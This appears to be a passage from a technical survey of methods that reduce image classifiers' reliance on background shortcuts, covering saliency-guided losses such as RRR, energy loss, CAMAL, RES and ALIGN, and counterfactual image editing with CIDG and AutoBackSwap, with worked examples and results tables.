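Recent work on images most often uses Grad-CAM. A late layer of an image network produces small grids, called feature maps, which each respond to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map takes little computation because the gradient only has to go back through the last few layers.

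The drawback of using a network's last feature maps is their low resolution. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard ResNet's last feature maps have seven by seven cells. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a bird's bill and the water behind it may fall in the same cell. In *SAGE*, Crum and Czajka (2025) argue that this low resolution limits what training with such maps can achieve, and they guide the network's internal representations instead.

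Setting negative values to zero also removes evidence against the class. If a model misclassifies a waterbird on land because land lowers the waterbird logit, the land's effect will not appear in the waterbird map, so a penalty on that map cannot correct it.

Correcting the explanation map has not reliably improved the trained model. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compared RRR with CDEP and with a version of RRR that uses Grad-CAM. The table gives test accuracy on Decoy MNIST and on a similar dataset made from pictures of clothes.

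| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, images without the shortcut | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Ordinary, images with the shortcut | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% |

RRR's original input gradient did best on both datasets. Grad-CAM may have done worse partly because its map has lower resolution, which suits it less to small squares in the corners. On the clothes, the networks trained with Grad-CAM and CDEP reached only about 90% accuracy on the training images, compared with 98.7% for RRR, so those penalties seem to have interfered with learning the task. On a third dataset of skin lesions, none of the three methods changed test accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

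In Hesse and colleagues' health-survey experiment, by contrast, accuracy rose as more draws improved the map. But the penalty in that experiment rewarded maps for concentrating on a few features, whichever those were, and used no human marks.

### Suppressing the map outside the marks, or also rewarding it inside

RRR and GradMask only suppress the map outside the marked region, so an almost blank map can score well on their losses. The table compares three possible maps for a photograph divided into four cells, where the bird fills the top two.

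| Map | Top cells (bird) | Bottom cells | Mean outside | Share inside | Mean outside minus mean inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.30 | 70% | −0.40 |
| Nearly blank | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 33% | +0.01 |
| On the bird | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 89% | −0.70 |

A loss that penalises the mean value outside the marks ranks the nearly blank map first, even though two thirds of its saliency is on the background. The losses corresponding to the last two columns also account for the marked region, and both rank the nearly blank map last.

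Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, proposed maximising the share inside. If $S_d$ is the map's value at pixel $d$, with negative values set to zero, their energy loss is

$$L_{\text{energy}} = -\frac{\sum_d m_d S_d}{\sum_d S_d}.$$

Making the whole map fainter changes the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so it achieves nothing.

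Rescaling the map can also prevent fading. When Rao and colleagues tested a generalised form of RRR's penalty, they first divided each map by its largest value. After this division, the squared values outside the marks sum to 2 for the nearly blank map, 0.31 for the spread-out map and 0.02 for the map on the bird.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use the difference in the last column. They compute Grad-CAM maps with values between 0 and 1 and compare two averages:

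$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_d m_d S_d}{\sum_d m_d}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_d (1-m_d)\, S_d}{\sum_d (1-m_d)}.$$

The mean inside the marked region is $\alpha$ and the mean outside it is $\beta$. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$, averaged over the images.

The two losses differ on a map that highlights only part of the bird. If one of the top cells is 1 and the other three cells are 0, the energy loss is at its minimum, since all the saliency is inside the marked region. CAMAL's loss is −0.5 for this map and −1 for a map that fills both top cells. The energy loss therefore rewards keeping the saliency within the marked region, whereas CAMAL's loss rewards filling it.

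The right treatment depends on whether a good model has to use the whole object. Hundal and colleagues argue that it does, because a model that relies on a small part may rely on it too much, but they acknowledge work that treats a part as enough. Ross and colleagues' objection to rewarding large relevant gradients also applies here, because nobody knows in advance how much each part of the bird should matter. HINT, a method for visual question answering, is less strict and rewards the model only for ranking regions in the order people do.

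A loss that rewards attribution inside the marked region but does not penalize it elsewhere does not work well either. Rao and colleagues tested an existing loss of this kind, and it barely changed the attribution maps.

They compared the losses on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two standard collections of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification performance and the share of saliency inside the boxes. The L1 loss, which pushes the map towards 1 everywhere inside the box and 0 elsewhere, gave the best trade-off when they measured the overlap between the map and the box instead. Each loss therefore did best on the measure it most resembles, and the energy loss differs from its measure only in sign.

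### One backward pass for a whole batch

Grad-CAM needs the gradient of each image's target logit, so a straightforward implementation runs 32 backward passes for a batch of 32 images. Hundal and colleagues instead sum the logits and run a single backward pass.

Differentiating the sum of the images' logits gives the same gradient for each image as differentiating its logit alone. This is because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the logit of one image has a derivative of zero with respect to the feature maps of another. For example, suppose the logit of one image is $3a_1$ and the logit of another is $5a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are activations computed from the respective images. The sum, $3a_1 + 5a_2$, has a derivative of 3 with respect to $a_1$ and 5 with respect to $a_2$.

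The argument requires the network to process each image independently. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, violates this requirement during training because it uses averages over the whole batch. This is a problem only if such a layer comes after the feature maps used for Grad-CAM, since the gradient stops at those maps.

The single pass still processes 32 images, so the saving is in the number of passes. Hundal and colleagues found that, compared with using no saliency loss, CAMAL lengthened training by at most 5% for a small ResNet and by 30% to 73% for five other architectures.

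### CAMAL's results

Hundal and colleagues trained six architectures on three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flowers. The architectures included convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and trains ten models, each tested on a different part. All three datasets come with segmentation masks, which outline the object.

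Their main baseline also guides the model's saliency maps, but it needs no human marks. It gets its reference regions by applying Grad-CAM to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text.

Intersection over union measures how well the map aligns with the true mask. It is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Only pixels where the map exceeds 0.7 count as part of the map. Average scores for CAMAL ranged from 33.8 to 80.7 out of 100, and scores for the CLIP baseline ranged from 1.8 to 12.5.

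This measure favours CAMAL, whose loss trains the map to fill the mask. A map that peaks on a cat's face and stays within the cat would score only 10 if its bright part covered a tenth of the animal, so low scores do not show that the other models relied on the background.

CAMAL uses different regions from the baseline and perhaps a different loss, since Hundal and colleagues do not specify the baseline's loss. Separating the effects of the regions and the loss would require training with each loss on each kind of region. An appendix gives some evidence about both effects but does not include this experiment.

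In the appendix, Hundal and colleagues test the loss without training a model. They shifted, shrank or enlarged true masks in steps and treated the results as saliency maps. A good loss should rise as the distortion gets worse, and CAMAL's loss did so almost perfectly in all three cases. A suppress-only loss did equally well when the mask grew, but it followed shifts poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.50. It did not respond to shrinking, because a shrunken mask never extends beyond the original.

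The test confirms that a suppress-only loss gives no signal when a map covers too little of the object. It does not show how a model trained with that loss on the *true* masks would have scored.

The appendix shows examples in which CLIP's regions are fragmented or fall on the background. It also reports that models trained without a saliency loss scored between 1.8 and 14.4, which was higher than the CLIP baseline in 12 of the 18 combinations. The baseline is therefore weak, and CAMAL's lead over it is about as large as its lead over ordinary training. It is unknown how much of that lead comes from rewarding saliency inside the marks and how much comes from having accurate masks.

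The choice of comparison matters even more for faithfulness. Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels from most to least important on the map and tracked the model's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. The area under the confidence curve was 39% lower for CAMAL than for the CLIP baseline. In the reverse test, which restores the pixels of a black image in the same order, the area was 35% higher. Compared with ordinary training, the areas were only 13.6% lower and 6.4% higher. Each run used one test image per class, or three images for the ultrasound scans.

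CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations. Some gains were large, such as a rise from 71.9% to 83.8% for one network on the ultrasound scans, but for the most accurate architecture the two never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. CAMAL was more accurate than the CLIP baseline in only half of the combinations. With one transformer on the cats and dogs, CAMAL scored 73.2 for overlap and the baseline 5.1, but the baseline was slightly more accurate, at 91.5% to 90.6%.

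If very different regions lead to similar accuracy, the gains may have little to do with where the marks are. Crum and Czajka raise this possibility for several saliency-guided methods, whose improvements could come from general regularisation, as with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Hundal and colleagues also took their test images from the same datasets as their training images, so their results provide little evidence about whether CAMAL stops a model from using a shortcut.

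They also trained agents to play four scenarios based on the video game *Doom*, adding the same loss to a standard reinforcement-learning method. The maps overlapped more with the relevant objects, but the improvement in the agents' scores was not statistically significant.

### Coarse boxes and small numbers of marks

Outlining an object takes much longer than drawing a box, but a box includes some background. Rao and colleagues tested how much the extra background matters by enlarging the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% during training. Results with the energy loss hardly changed, but results with the L1 loss became steadily worse.

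The difference comes from what each loss rewards. If each side of a box grows by 50%, its area becomes 2.25 times as large, so more than half of the new box lies outside the old one. The L1 loss pushes the saliency map to fill the whole enlarged box. The energy loss allows any distribution inside the box, so the classification loss can concentrate the saliency on whatever helps identify the object. Rao and colleagues used object outlines, available for some of the test images, to confirm that the energy loss put more of the saliency inside each box on the object itself.

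CAMAL's loss also rewards every marked pixel, so it should have the same difficulty with boxes as the L1 loss. Hundal and colleagues used only outlines, so they did not test this.

Few images need marks. On PASCAL VOC, Rao and colleagues marked 1% of the training set, or 25 images, with boxes. The share of saliency inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell by 0.3 points. Marking 10% of the images worked almost as well as marking all of them. Lee and colleagues' method, CRAYON, reduces the work per image because people only give yes-or-no answers about existing maps.

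Rao and colleagues found an overall trade-off between the quality of the maps and classification performance on ordinary test images, though some models improved on both. They attribute the trade-off to the background, which remains informative when test images resemble training images.

A shifted test set removes that advantage. Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows the bird on its usual background. They again provided boxes for only 1% of the images.

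| Training | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |

They then reversed the task by having the model classify the background and marking everything outside the box. The energy loss raised overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%. Because the birds and backgrounds in the training images always match, the labels are the same for both tasks and only the marks differ. The result is therefore good evidence that the marks changed what the models relied on. But the change was modest, since 56.1% accuracy on waterbirds over land is little better than guessing between two classes.

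### Inexact and incomplete marks

A mark can also cover too little. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *RES* that people tend to mark enough to justify the label and then stop. In one of their examples, an annotator explaining why a scene is wild nature outlined several flowers but missed another. A penalty on everything outside the marked region would train the model to ignore the missed flower.

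Hong, Chen and colleagues show formally in *From Attribution to Action* that leaving out relevant features never lowers the best possible predictor's expected error, and raises it if a missing feature carries information about the label that the remaining features don't. A soft penalty reduces the harm when a mark omits such a feature, for example when a box cuts off part of a bird's bill.

Gao and colleagues ask annotators for two kinds of marks. Let $F$ be 1 for pixels marked as important and $C$ be 1 for pixels marked as unimportant. The loss applies only to pixels with one of these marks, so the model is free to decide about the rest. For those pixels it has two parts:

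$$\max\bigl\{0,\ \lVert \hat S - (F - C)\rVert - \epsilon\bigr\} + d\bigl(S,\ h(F,C)\bigr).$$

In the first part, $\hat S$ is a simplified map that is 1 where the saliency map $S$ is above a threshold and −1 where it is below. Its target is 1 on important pixels and −1 on unimportant ones. Disagreements up to a total of $\epsilon$ add nothing to the loss, which allows for some mistakes in the marks.

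The second part measures the distance $d$ between the original map and the marks after the function $h$ has blurred them. The blur gives a pixel just inside a carelessly drawn line a target between 0 and 1. The RES-G version uses a fixed blur, and the RES-L version learns the blur during training.

Gao and colleagues tested RES with Grad-CAM maps and a ResNet-50 on two tasks: deciding whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, and whether a scene is natural or urban. Each task had only 100 training images. They compared RES with GRADIA and HAICS, two earlier losses that treat human marks as accurate.

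| Method | Accuracy, people | Overlap, people | Accuracy, scenes | Overlap, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 68.4% | 13.7 | 93.4% | 38.6 |
| GRADIA | 70.0% | 16.7 | 95.0% | 39.6 |
| HAICS | 69.3% | 17.6 | 94.9% | 41.3 |
| RES-G | 71.3% | 23.0 | 95.9% | 46.0 |
| RES-L | 70.4% | 23.6 | 95.5% | 44.6 |

RES improves accuracy over the earlier losses by about one percentage point, and each figure is an average of only five runs. The difference was clearer on the first task when Gao and colleagues reduced the training set to 10 or 20 images. GRADIA and HAICS did worse than training without marks, while RES did better. Gao and colleagues suggest that the earlier losses overfit to errors in the marks, which have more influence when there are so few marks.

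The tolerance $\epsilon$ does not seem to explain the advantage, since RES beat ordinary training at every value tested, including zero. As with CAMAL, the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment does not test for shortcuts.

### Training without human marks

At the 2026 AAAI conference, Hong and colleagues argued for doing without human masks because they take a lot of work to draw and can be inaccurate. Segmentation models such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) can produce masks automatically, but they divide an image into objects without identifying which ones matter for the task. In one example, the mask covers the area around some dogs but not the dogs themselves.

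Their method, ALIGN, trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. For each image $x$ the masker produces a soft mask $M(x)$ with values between 0 and 1. Its training raises the difference

$$f_y\bigl(x\odot M(x)\bigr) - f_y\bigl(x\odot(1-M(x))\bigr),$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the true class. The classifier should be confident when it sees only the part that the mask keeps, and unsure when it sees only the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between updating the masker and updating the classifier, whose Grad-CAM map has to match the current mask.

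To test ALIGN's learned masks, Hong and colleagues replaced them with masks from SAM and, as a crude alternative, with the brightness of each pixel. In their table, ALIGN's masks raised accuracy on six of the eight datasets compared with training without masks, whereas SAM's lowered it on six and the brightness masks lowered it on four. The brightness masks did better than SAM's on six. These accuracy results do not support the paper's claim that both replacements improve on training without masks.

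These results support the claim that poor masks can do harm. The experiments include no human masks, so they do not show that learned masks are better than human ones.

Hong and colleagues also trained models on one collection of photographs and tested them on others. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods for eight of twelve pairs of collections, but for the other four it was less accurate than ordinary training. When they trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, ALIGN reached 65.8%, compared with 73.4% for ordinary training.

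Replacing human marks in this way has a more basic problem. The masker learns what is relevant from the classifier, so if the classifier uses a shortcut, the mask will tend to include it. The background model from the start, with the logit $x_1 + x_2 + 4x_3 - 3$, is an example. For a web-footed, long-billed bird on water, a mask that keeps only the water gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The removed part, the bird, has a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the difference in probability is 0.46. For a mask that keeps only the bird, the difference is −0.46. The water mask therefore scores better on the masker's objective, and the next update would train the classifier's map to match it.

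An older method without marks has the same limitation. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) hides the features with the smallest gradients and trains the model to give similar predictions with and without them. This can make the saliency maps less noisy, but it doesn't hide a shortcut with a large gradient or discourage the model from using it. Ross and colleagues' find-another-explanation procedure also starts without marks, but a person then chooses among the resulting models.

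## How CIDG changes the images instead of the gradients

In CIDG, Chang and colleagues use the relevance mask to divide a photograph into object and background, replace one of the two, and train the model on the edited photograph alongside the original. The loss contains no input gradients, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. Ross and colleagues had considered training on inputs with parts changed, but decided against it.

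### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image keeps the background and replaces the marked region. If $x$ is the photograph, $m$ the relevance mask and $\hat x$ the replacement pixels, it is

$$\phi_{\text{cf}}(x, m) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\hat x, \qquad \hat x \sim p_{\text{infill}}(\hat x \mid x_{m=0}).$$

The second expression means that an infilling procedure replaces the marked region and may use the pixels outside it. For a photograph of a duck on a lake, the result is the lake without the duck.

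The original label no longer applies, but there is usually no correct label to put in its place, since a classifier of animals has no class for an empty lake. Chang and colleagues label the image "not $y$", where $y$ is the original class, and minimise

$$L_{\text{cf}} = -\log\bigl(1 - P(y \mid \phi_{\text{cf}}(x, m))\bigr).$$

This loss is 2.3 if the model still gives the original class a probability of 0.9 after the duck is removed, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Zaidan and colleagues applied the same idea to text with their contrast documents.

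Chang and colleagues tried two other losses. The first trained the model to give every class the same probability, because they reasoned that an image without an object belongs to no class. This did little to remove the shortcut. The second trained the model to spread the probability evenly over all classes except the original. It also worked less well than $L_{\text{cf}}$, which rules out the original class without specifying how to divide the probability among the others.

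With only two classes, however, training the model to rule out one class trains it to predict the other. On Waterbirds, $1 - P(\text{waterbird})$ is the probability of "landbird", so $L_{\text{cf}}$ is identical to the cross-entropy for the label "landbird". CIDG therefore trains the model to label an empty lake "landbird" and an empty forest "waterbird". This goes further than ignoring the background, because it rewards the model for linking each background to the type of bird that usually doesn't appear there. It will probably improve accuracy when birds appear on unexpected backgrounds and reduce it somewhat when they appear on the usual ones.

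### Factual images and the combined loss

A factual image keeps the marked region and replaces the background:

$$\phi_{\text{f}}(x, m) = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot\hat x, \qquad \hat x \sim p_{\text{infill}}(\hat x \mid x_{m=1}).$$

The duck is still there, so the label stays the same and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Adding the losses for the original and both edited images gives

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(y, \hat y(x)\bigr) + L_{\text{cf}} + L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(y, \hat y(\phi_{\text{f}}(x, m))\bigr),$$

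where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\hat y$ is the model's prediction. All three terms have the same weight. Chang and colleagues also test each kind of image alone by leaving out the other term.

The background model, with the logit $x_1 + x_2 + 4x_3 - 3$, and the bird model, with the logit $5x_1 + x_2 - 3$, show what the extra terms do. Suppose a photograph shows a web-footed, long-billed waterbird on water. The counterfactual image is the same photograph without either bird feature, and the factual image is the photograph with something neutral in place of the water.

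| Image | Target | Background model: probability of "waterbird" | Loss | Bird model: probability of "waterbird" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | waterbird | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.95 | 0.049 |
| Counterfactual (water, no bird) | not waterbird | 0.73 | 1.313 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Factual (bird, no water) | waterbird | 0.27 | 1.313 | 0.95 | 0.049 |
| Total | | | 2.68 | | 0.15 |

Only the edited images can distinguish the two models, and each corrects different weights in the background model. The counterfactual image contains no bird, so it can change only the weight on water and the constant. The derivative of its loss with respect to the water weight is 0.73. The factual image contains no water, so it changes the weights on the feet and the bill, with a derivative of −0.73 for each. The original photograph adds −0.05 to each of these three derivatives. With a learning rate of 0.1, one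 step lowers the water weight from 4 to 3.93 and raises the other two from 1 to 1.08. A step with RRR's penalty can instead lower the weight on the feet as a side effect.

CIDG processes up to three images for every photograph, but it avoids RRR's second backward pass. It also makes large edits. A factual image removes the whole lake, whereas a gradient penalty controls only the model's response to very small changes. However, the model learns to ignore only the kinds of replacement it sees in training, so the choice of what fills the removed region matters a great deal.

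### What to put in the gap

Chang and colleagues compare several infills, some for only one kind of image.

| Infill | Replacement pixels | Kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Mid-grey everywhere | Counterfactual |
| Random | A random colour plus separate noise at each pixel | Both |
| Shuffle | The region's own pixels in random order | Both |
| Tile | Copies of the largest rectangle of background that doesn't touch the object | Counterfactual |
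| CAGAN | Plausible scenery from a generative network | Counterfactual |
| Mixed-Rand | Tiled background from a photograph of another class | Factual |
| FGSM | The original background plus adversarial noise | Factual |

CAGAN, the Contextual Attention GAN, is an inpainting network, which fills in missing parts of an image. Chang and colleagues used a version its developers had already trained on ImageNet.

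FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, shifts each pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the model's loss. Chang and colleagues apply it only to the background. If $\epsilon$ is small, this raises the loss by approximately

$$\epsilon\sum_d (1-m_d)\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial x_d}\right|,$$

so training on the result would act much like a penalty on background gradients. This is the one infill that brings CIDG close to RRR. But the values they tried, from 0.15 to 0.9, are large compared with the range of pixel values, and the approximation is unreliable over such distances. A stronger attack that takes several steps performed about the same and needed more computation.

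The shape of the removed region matters as well as what fills it. A grey patch cut exactly to a duck's outline still shows the shape of a duck, and labelling the image "not waterbird" would train the model not to use that shape to recognise waterbirds. Chang and colleagues therefore used rectangular boxes for the counterfactual images on ImageNet-9, even though exact outlines were available. They kept the outlines for factual images, where the object is still present and its shape does no harm, because a box would carry some of the old background into the new image.

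In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured how much information such a gap can hold. Their task is to match photographs of the same individual jaguar, which should depend on the pattern of its coat. They removed the jaguar from each test photograph in two ways, by blacking it out along its outline and by having FLUX.1-Fill, a recent image generator, paint jungle over it. For MiewID-MSv2, a network trained on wildlife, the matching score on the blacked-out photographs was 85% of the score on cut-out jaguars, but repainting reduced this to 52%. Repainting lowered the score for 14 of the 16 systems tested without further training. The experiment does not measure how such gaps affect training, but a network that can use a silhouette to match jaguars could also learn from silhouettes during training.

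An unnatural fill lets the model easily lower the loss without giving up the shortcut. It can learn that a grey rectangle means "not waterbird" and still rely on water in untouched photographs. Factual images have the same weakness, because a model could learn to use the bird only when the background is noise and otherwise keep using the water.

### Why CIDG appears among gradient methods

CIDG uses the same marks as RRR for the same purpose. According to Chang and colleagues, a saliency penalty breaks the link between background and label through the model, while their method breaks it through the data. They also report which parts of the image their models' saliency maps highlight, which makes it natural to compare CIDG with methods that train those maps.

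The CIDG paper also uses a saliency penalty as its main baseline. RRR's original penalty on the summed log probabilities did not perform well in the paper's tests, so the baseline is a version of GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the target logit. The paper also adds this penalty to CIDG's loss, and on all three datasets the highest score on the hardest shifted test set comes from a combination that includes it. A comparison that uses only the paper's best scores therefore credits CIDG alone with results obtained by adding a gradient penalty to its loss.

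### The three datasets

ImageNet-9 groups photographs from ImageNet into nine broad classes, each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. Three of its test sets place objects cut from the test photographs on new backgrounds. In Mixed-Same, the background comes from another image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random different class, and in Mixed-Next, from the next class in a fixed order. A model that relies on the background should do well on Mixed-Same and poorly on the other two.

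**Waterbirds** takes its birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and its backgrounds from the Places dataset. Chang and colleagues divide its test images into two sets of 2,897. One set shows birds on their usual backgrounds, and the other shows waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The validation set is balanced, so researchers can use it to detect whether a model relies on the background.

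**Caltech Camera Traps** has 57,868 photographs from 20 locations in the American Southwest, taken by cameras that biologists set up to be triggered by motion or heat. The task is to recognise the animal, with 15 classes. The backgrounds are real, but each camera always photographs the same scene, so a network can learn which animals are common at each location. One test set has 15,827 images from locations in the training data, and another has 23,275 from new locations. Because some animals are far more common than others, Chang and colleagues report multi-class AUC instead of accuracy.

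### Accuracy on the shifted test sets

All results are averages over three runs of a ResNet-50 variant with different random seeds. The table shows results on the most difficult test set for each dataset.

| Training | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Next | Waterbirds, flipped | Camera Traps, new locations (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.5 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| Saliency penalty | 48.5 | 77.6 | 72.2 |
| Best counterfactual infill | 50.0 (CAGAN) | 85.6 (CAGAN) | 70.8 (random) |
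| Best factual infill | 53.3 (shuffle) | 80.7 (random) | 71.9 (FGSM) |
| Both kinds of image | 54.2 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| Both kinds and the penalty | 55.5 | 90.6 | 73.2 |
| Counterfactual tile and the penalty | | | 74.0 |

On ImageNet-9, almost all of the gain came from changing the images. The penalty alone added 1.0 point, less than its standard deviation of 1.4 between runs, and its best weight was the smallest that Chang and colleagues tried. Adding the penalty to counterfactual or factual images alone slightly lowered accuracy on Mixed-Next. Adding it to both together raised accuracy there from 54.2% to 55.5%, but the standard deviation of the higher figure was 2.1, and on Mixed-Rand it lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 58.0%.

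Factual shuffling also raised accuracy on the unedited test images from 82.0% to 83.5%, even though the background is helpful there. Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra images simply give the model more examples of the objects. To measure reliance on the background separately, they compared each test image with its Mixed-Next version, which puts the same object on a background from the next class. The ordinary model gave that next class a probability 10.1 percentage points higher on the Mixed-Next version. The penalty reduced the difference to 9.9 points, factual shuffling to 9.2, counterfactual images to 7.4, and the combination to 6.8. Factual shuffling was the most accurate single method, but counterfactual images did more to stop the background from changing the prediction.

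Tile infill was the clearest failure. Counterfactual images with tiled gaps left accuracy on unedited images at 81.9%, but lowered it from 71.0% to 58.8% on Mixed-Same and from 47.5% to 45.9% on Mixed-Next, probably because the mixed test images also have tiled backgrounds. Chang and colleagues mention that these images come from the same procedure as their Mixed-Rand infill, which uses tiling. They left that infill out of the ImageNet-9 tests because it would have had an unfair advantage. A model that has learned that visible tiling means "not $y$" would be misled by all the mixed images, even those with a helpful background.

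The methods helped at every training set size tested, but adding ImageNet photographs without boxes reduced their advantage, since CIDG can't edit a photograph without a mark.

On Waterbirds, the effect is too large to be explained by differences between random seeds. Using both kinds of image raised accuracy on flipped backgrounds from 76.1% to 89.6%, and the penalty added one more point. Accuracy on the usual backgrounds fell from 98.4% to 94.8%, as expected if the counterfactual loss rewards the opposite association. Average accuracy across the two equally sized test sets still rose from 87.3% to 92.7% with all three methods.

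Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes the training labels slightly less certain and uses no human marks, reached 78.7% on flipped backgrounds, compared with 77.6% for the penalty alone. Several infills did worse than ordinary training: counterfactual random noise (73.2%), counterfactual shuffling (71.7%) and adversarial backgrounds (69.3%). Grey infill averaged 81.9%, but with a standard deviation of 4.9 between runs.

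The penalty had its best result on Camera Traps. At new locations, it did better than any single infill, and using both kinds of image scored only 0.1 points higher. Chang and colleagues note that the CAGAN network had never seen camera-trap images and might do better if trained on them. The highest score, 74.0, came from combining the penalty with tile infill, the method that failed on ImageNet-9. This is clearly above the 70.2 from ordinary training, but the lead over the penalty alone is less certain, given standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.1. The penalty also raised the AUC from 82.1 to 86.6 at locations the model had already seen. This gain is larger than the one at new locations, so the penalty may help in ways that have little to do with a change of background.

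### Newer image generators

Recent image generators can repaint part of a photograph far more convincingly than CAGAN, which dates from 2018, and several research teams have used them to make similar training images. These teams usually report worst-group accuracy, which on Waterbirds is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, use Stable Diffusion 2 to replace the object in an image with one from the other class. A waterbird on a lake becomes a landbird on the same lake. The edited image has a definite label, so the "not $y$" loss is unnecessary. A segmentation model finds the bird. The method learns a description of each class from 20 to 40 example images, because the words "landbird" and "waterbird" alone don't guide the generator well enough.

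The method discards a generated image if an ordinarily trained classifier still gives the old class too high a probability, or if integrated gradients attribute too little of the new class's score to the repainted region. On Waterbirds, it discarded about a third of the images. On a dataset of cats and dogs, it discarded 299 of the 400 images in which the generator was supposed to turn a dog into a cat, often because the dog was tiny or missing from the original photograph. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.0% with this filter, 91.3% without it and 74.6% with ordinary training.

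Researchers have also used newer tools to repaint factual images. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) locate and outline the object automatically, then use FLUX.1-Fill to paint four new backgrounds from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". Before training the classifier, they train the network to give similar internal representations to the same bird on different backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5% with this step and 89.6% when they used the generated images only as extra training data.

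Both versions also use Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Yadav and colleagues list 91.6% for Group DRO with no generated images. Judging by the lower figure, adding realistic new backgrounds doesn't guarantee an improvement over Group DRO alone, although Group DRO requires a label for the background of each training image. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality and variety of the generated images.

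Figures from different papers are hard to compare. For the same method, Yadav and colleagues report 88.4% and Yazdan Parast and colleagues report 93.0%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) obtained only 82.2% with Group DRO in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, where they chose the final model by its ordinary validation accuracy.

Roder and Schweighofer also retested CIDG directly. They replaced CAGAN with AOT-GAN, a newer inpainting network, and compared CIDG with their own method, AutoBackSwap. AutoBackSwap cuts out every object and fills the gap, then resizes, moves and rotates each object and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. The resulting images are factual, and the method uses no counterfactual images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

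| Test | Ordinary | CIDG | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds, trained without the 240 exceptions | 33.4% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| The same, with a vision transformer | 21.4% | 45.5% | 89.8% |
| Spawrious, hardest version with two backgrounds per class | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

The second row is strong evidence for both CIDG and AutoBackSwap. With the exceptions removed, bird and background always match in training, so a model can fit the labels as well from the background as from the bird. Roder and Schweighofer also trained models with five other methods meant to reduce reliance on the background, including Group DRO, and all five scored below 30%. CIDG's fall to 45.5% with a vision transformer is harder to interpret, because they did not retune any of the methods for the new architecture.

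AutoBackSwap's large lead on Waterbirds may be partly because the test images were made the same way as its training images, by pasting birds onto unrelated backgrounds. Chang and colleagues excluded swapped backgrounds from their ImageNet-9 tests for this reason. Spawrious (dogs in different landscapes) and Spurious Vehicles instead use whole scenes generated by text-to-image models. CIDG was slightly ahead on Spurious Vehicles and on two of the six versions of Spawrious, and AutoBackSwap was ahead on the other four.

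The effect of the infill method also differs between the two papers. In AutoBackSwap, AOT-GAN was only about two percentage points better than simple fills such as scrambled pixels or the average background colour. In CIDG's Waterbirds results, CAGAN and shuffled pixels differed by 14 points. This makes sense because a counterfactual image's label depends on the object's absence, so any oddity in the filled area becomes a clue to the label. In AutoBackSwap, the filled area is part of a background that can appear behind an object of any class.

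Roder and Schweighofer argue that AutoBackSwap has the further advantage of needing only the usual classification loss, while CIDG's additional loss terms may be hard to balance in practice.

### Annotation cost and shortcuts inside the marked region

CIDG needs a mark on every image it edits. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that marking images can be expensive and suggest getting the marks from segmentation models or from trained classifiers' heatmaps. Heatmaps are riskier because, like ALIGN's learned masks, they can include the shortcut.

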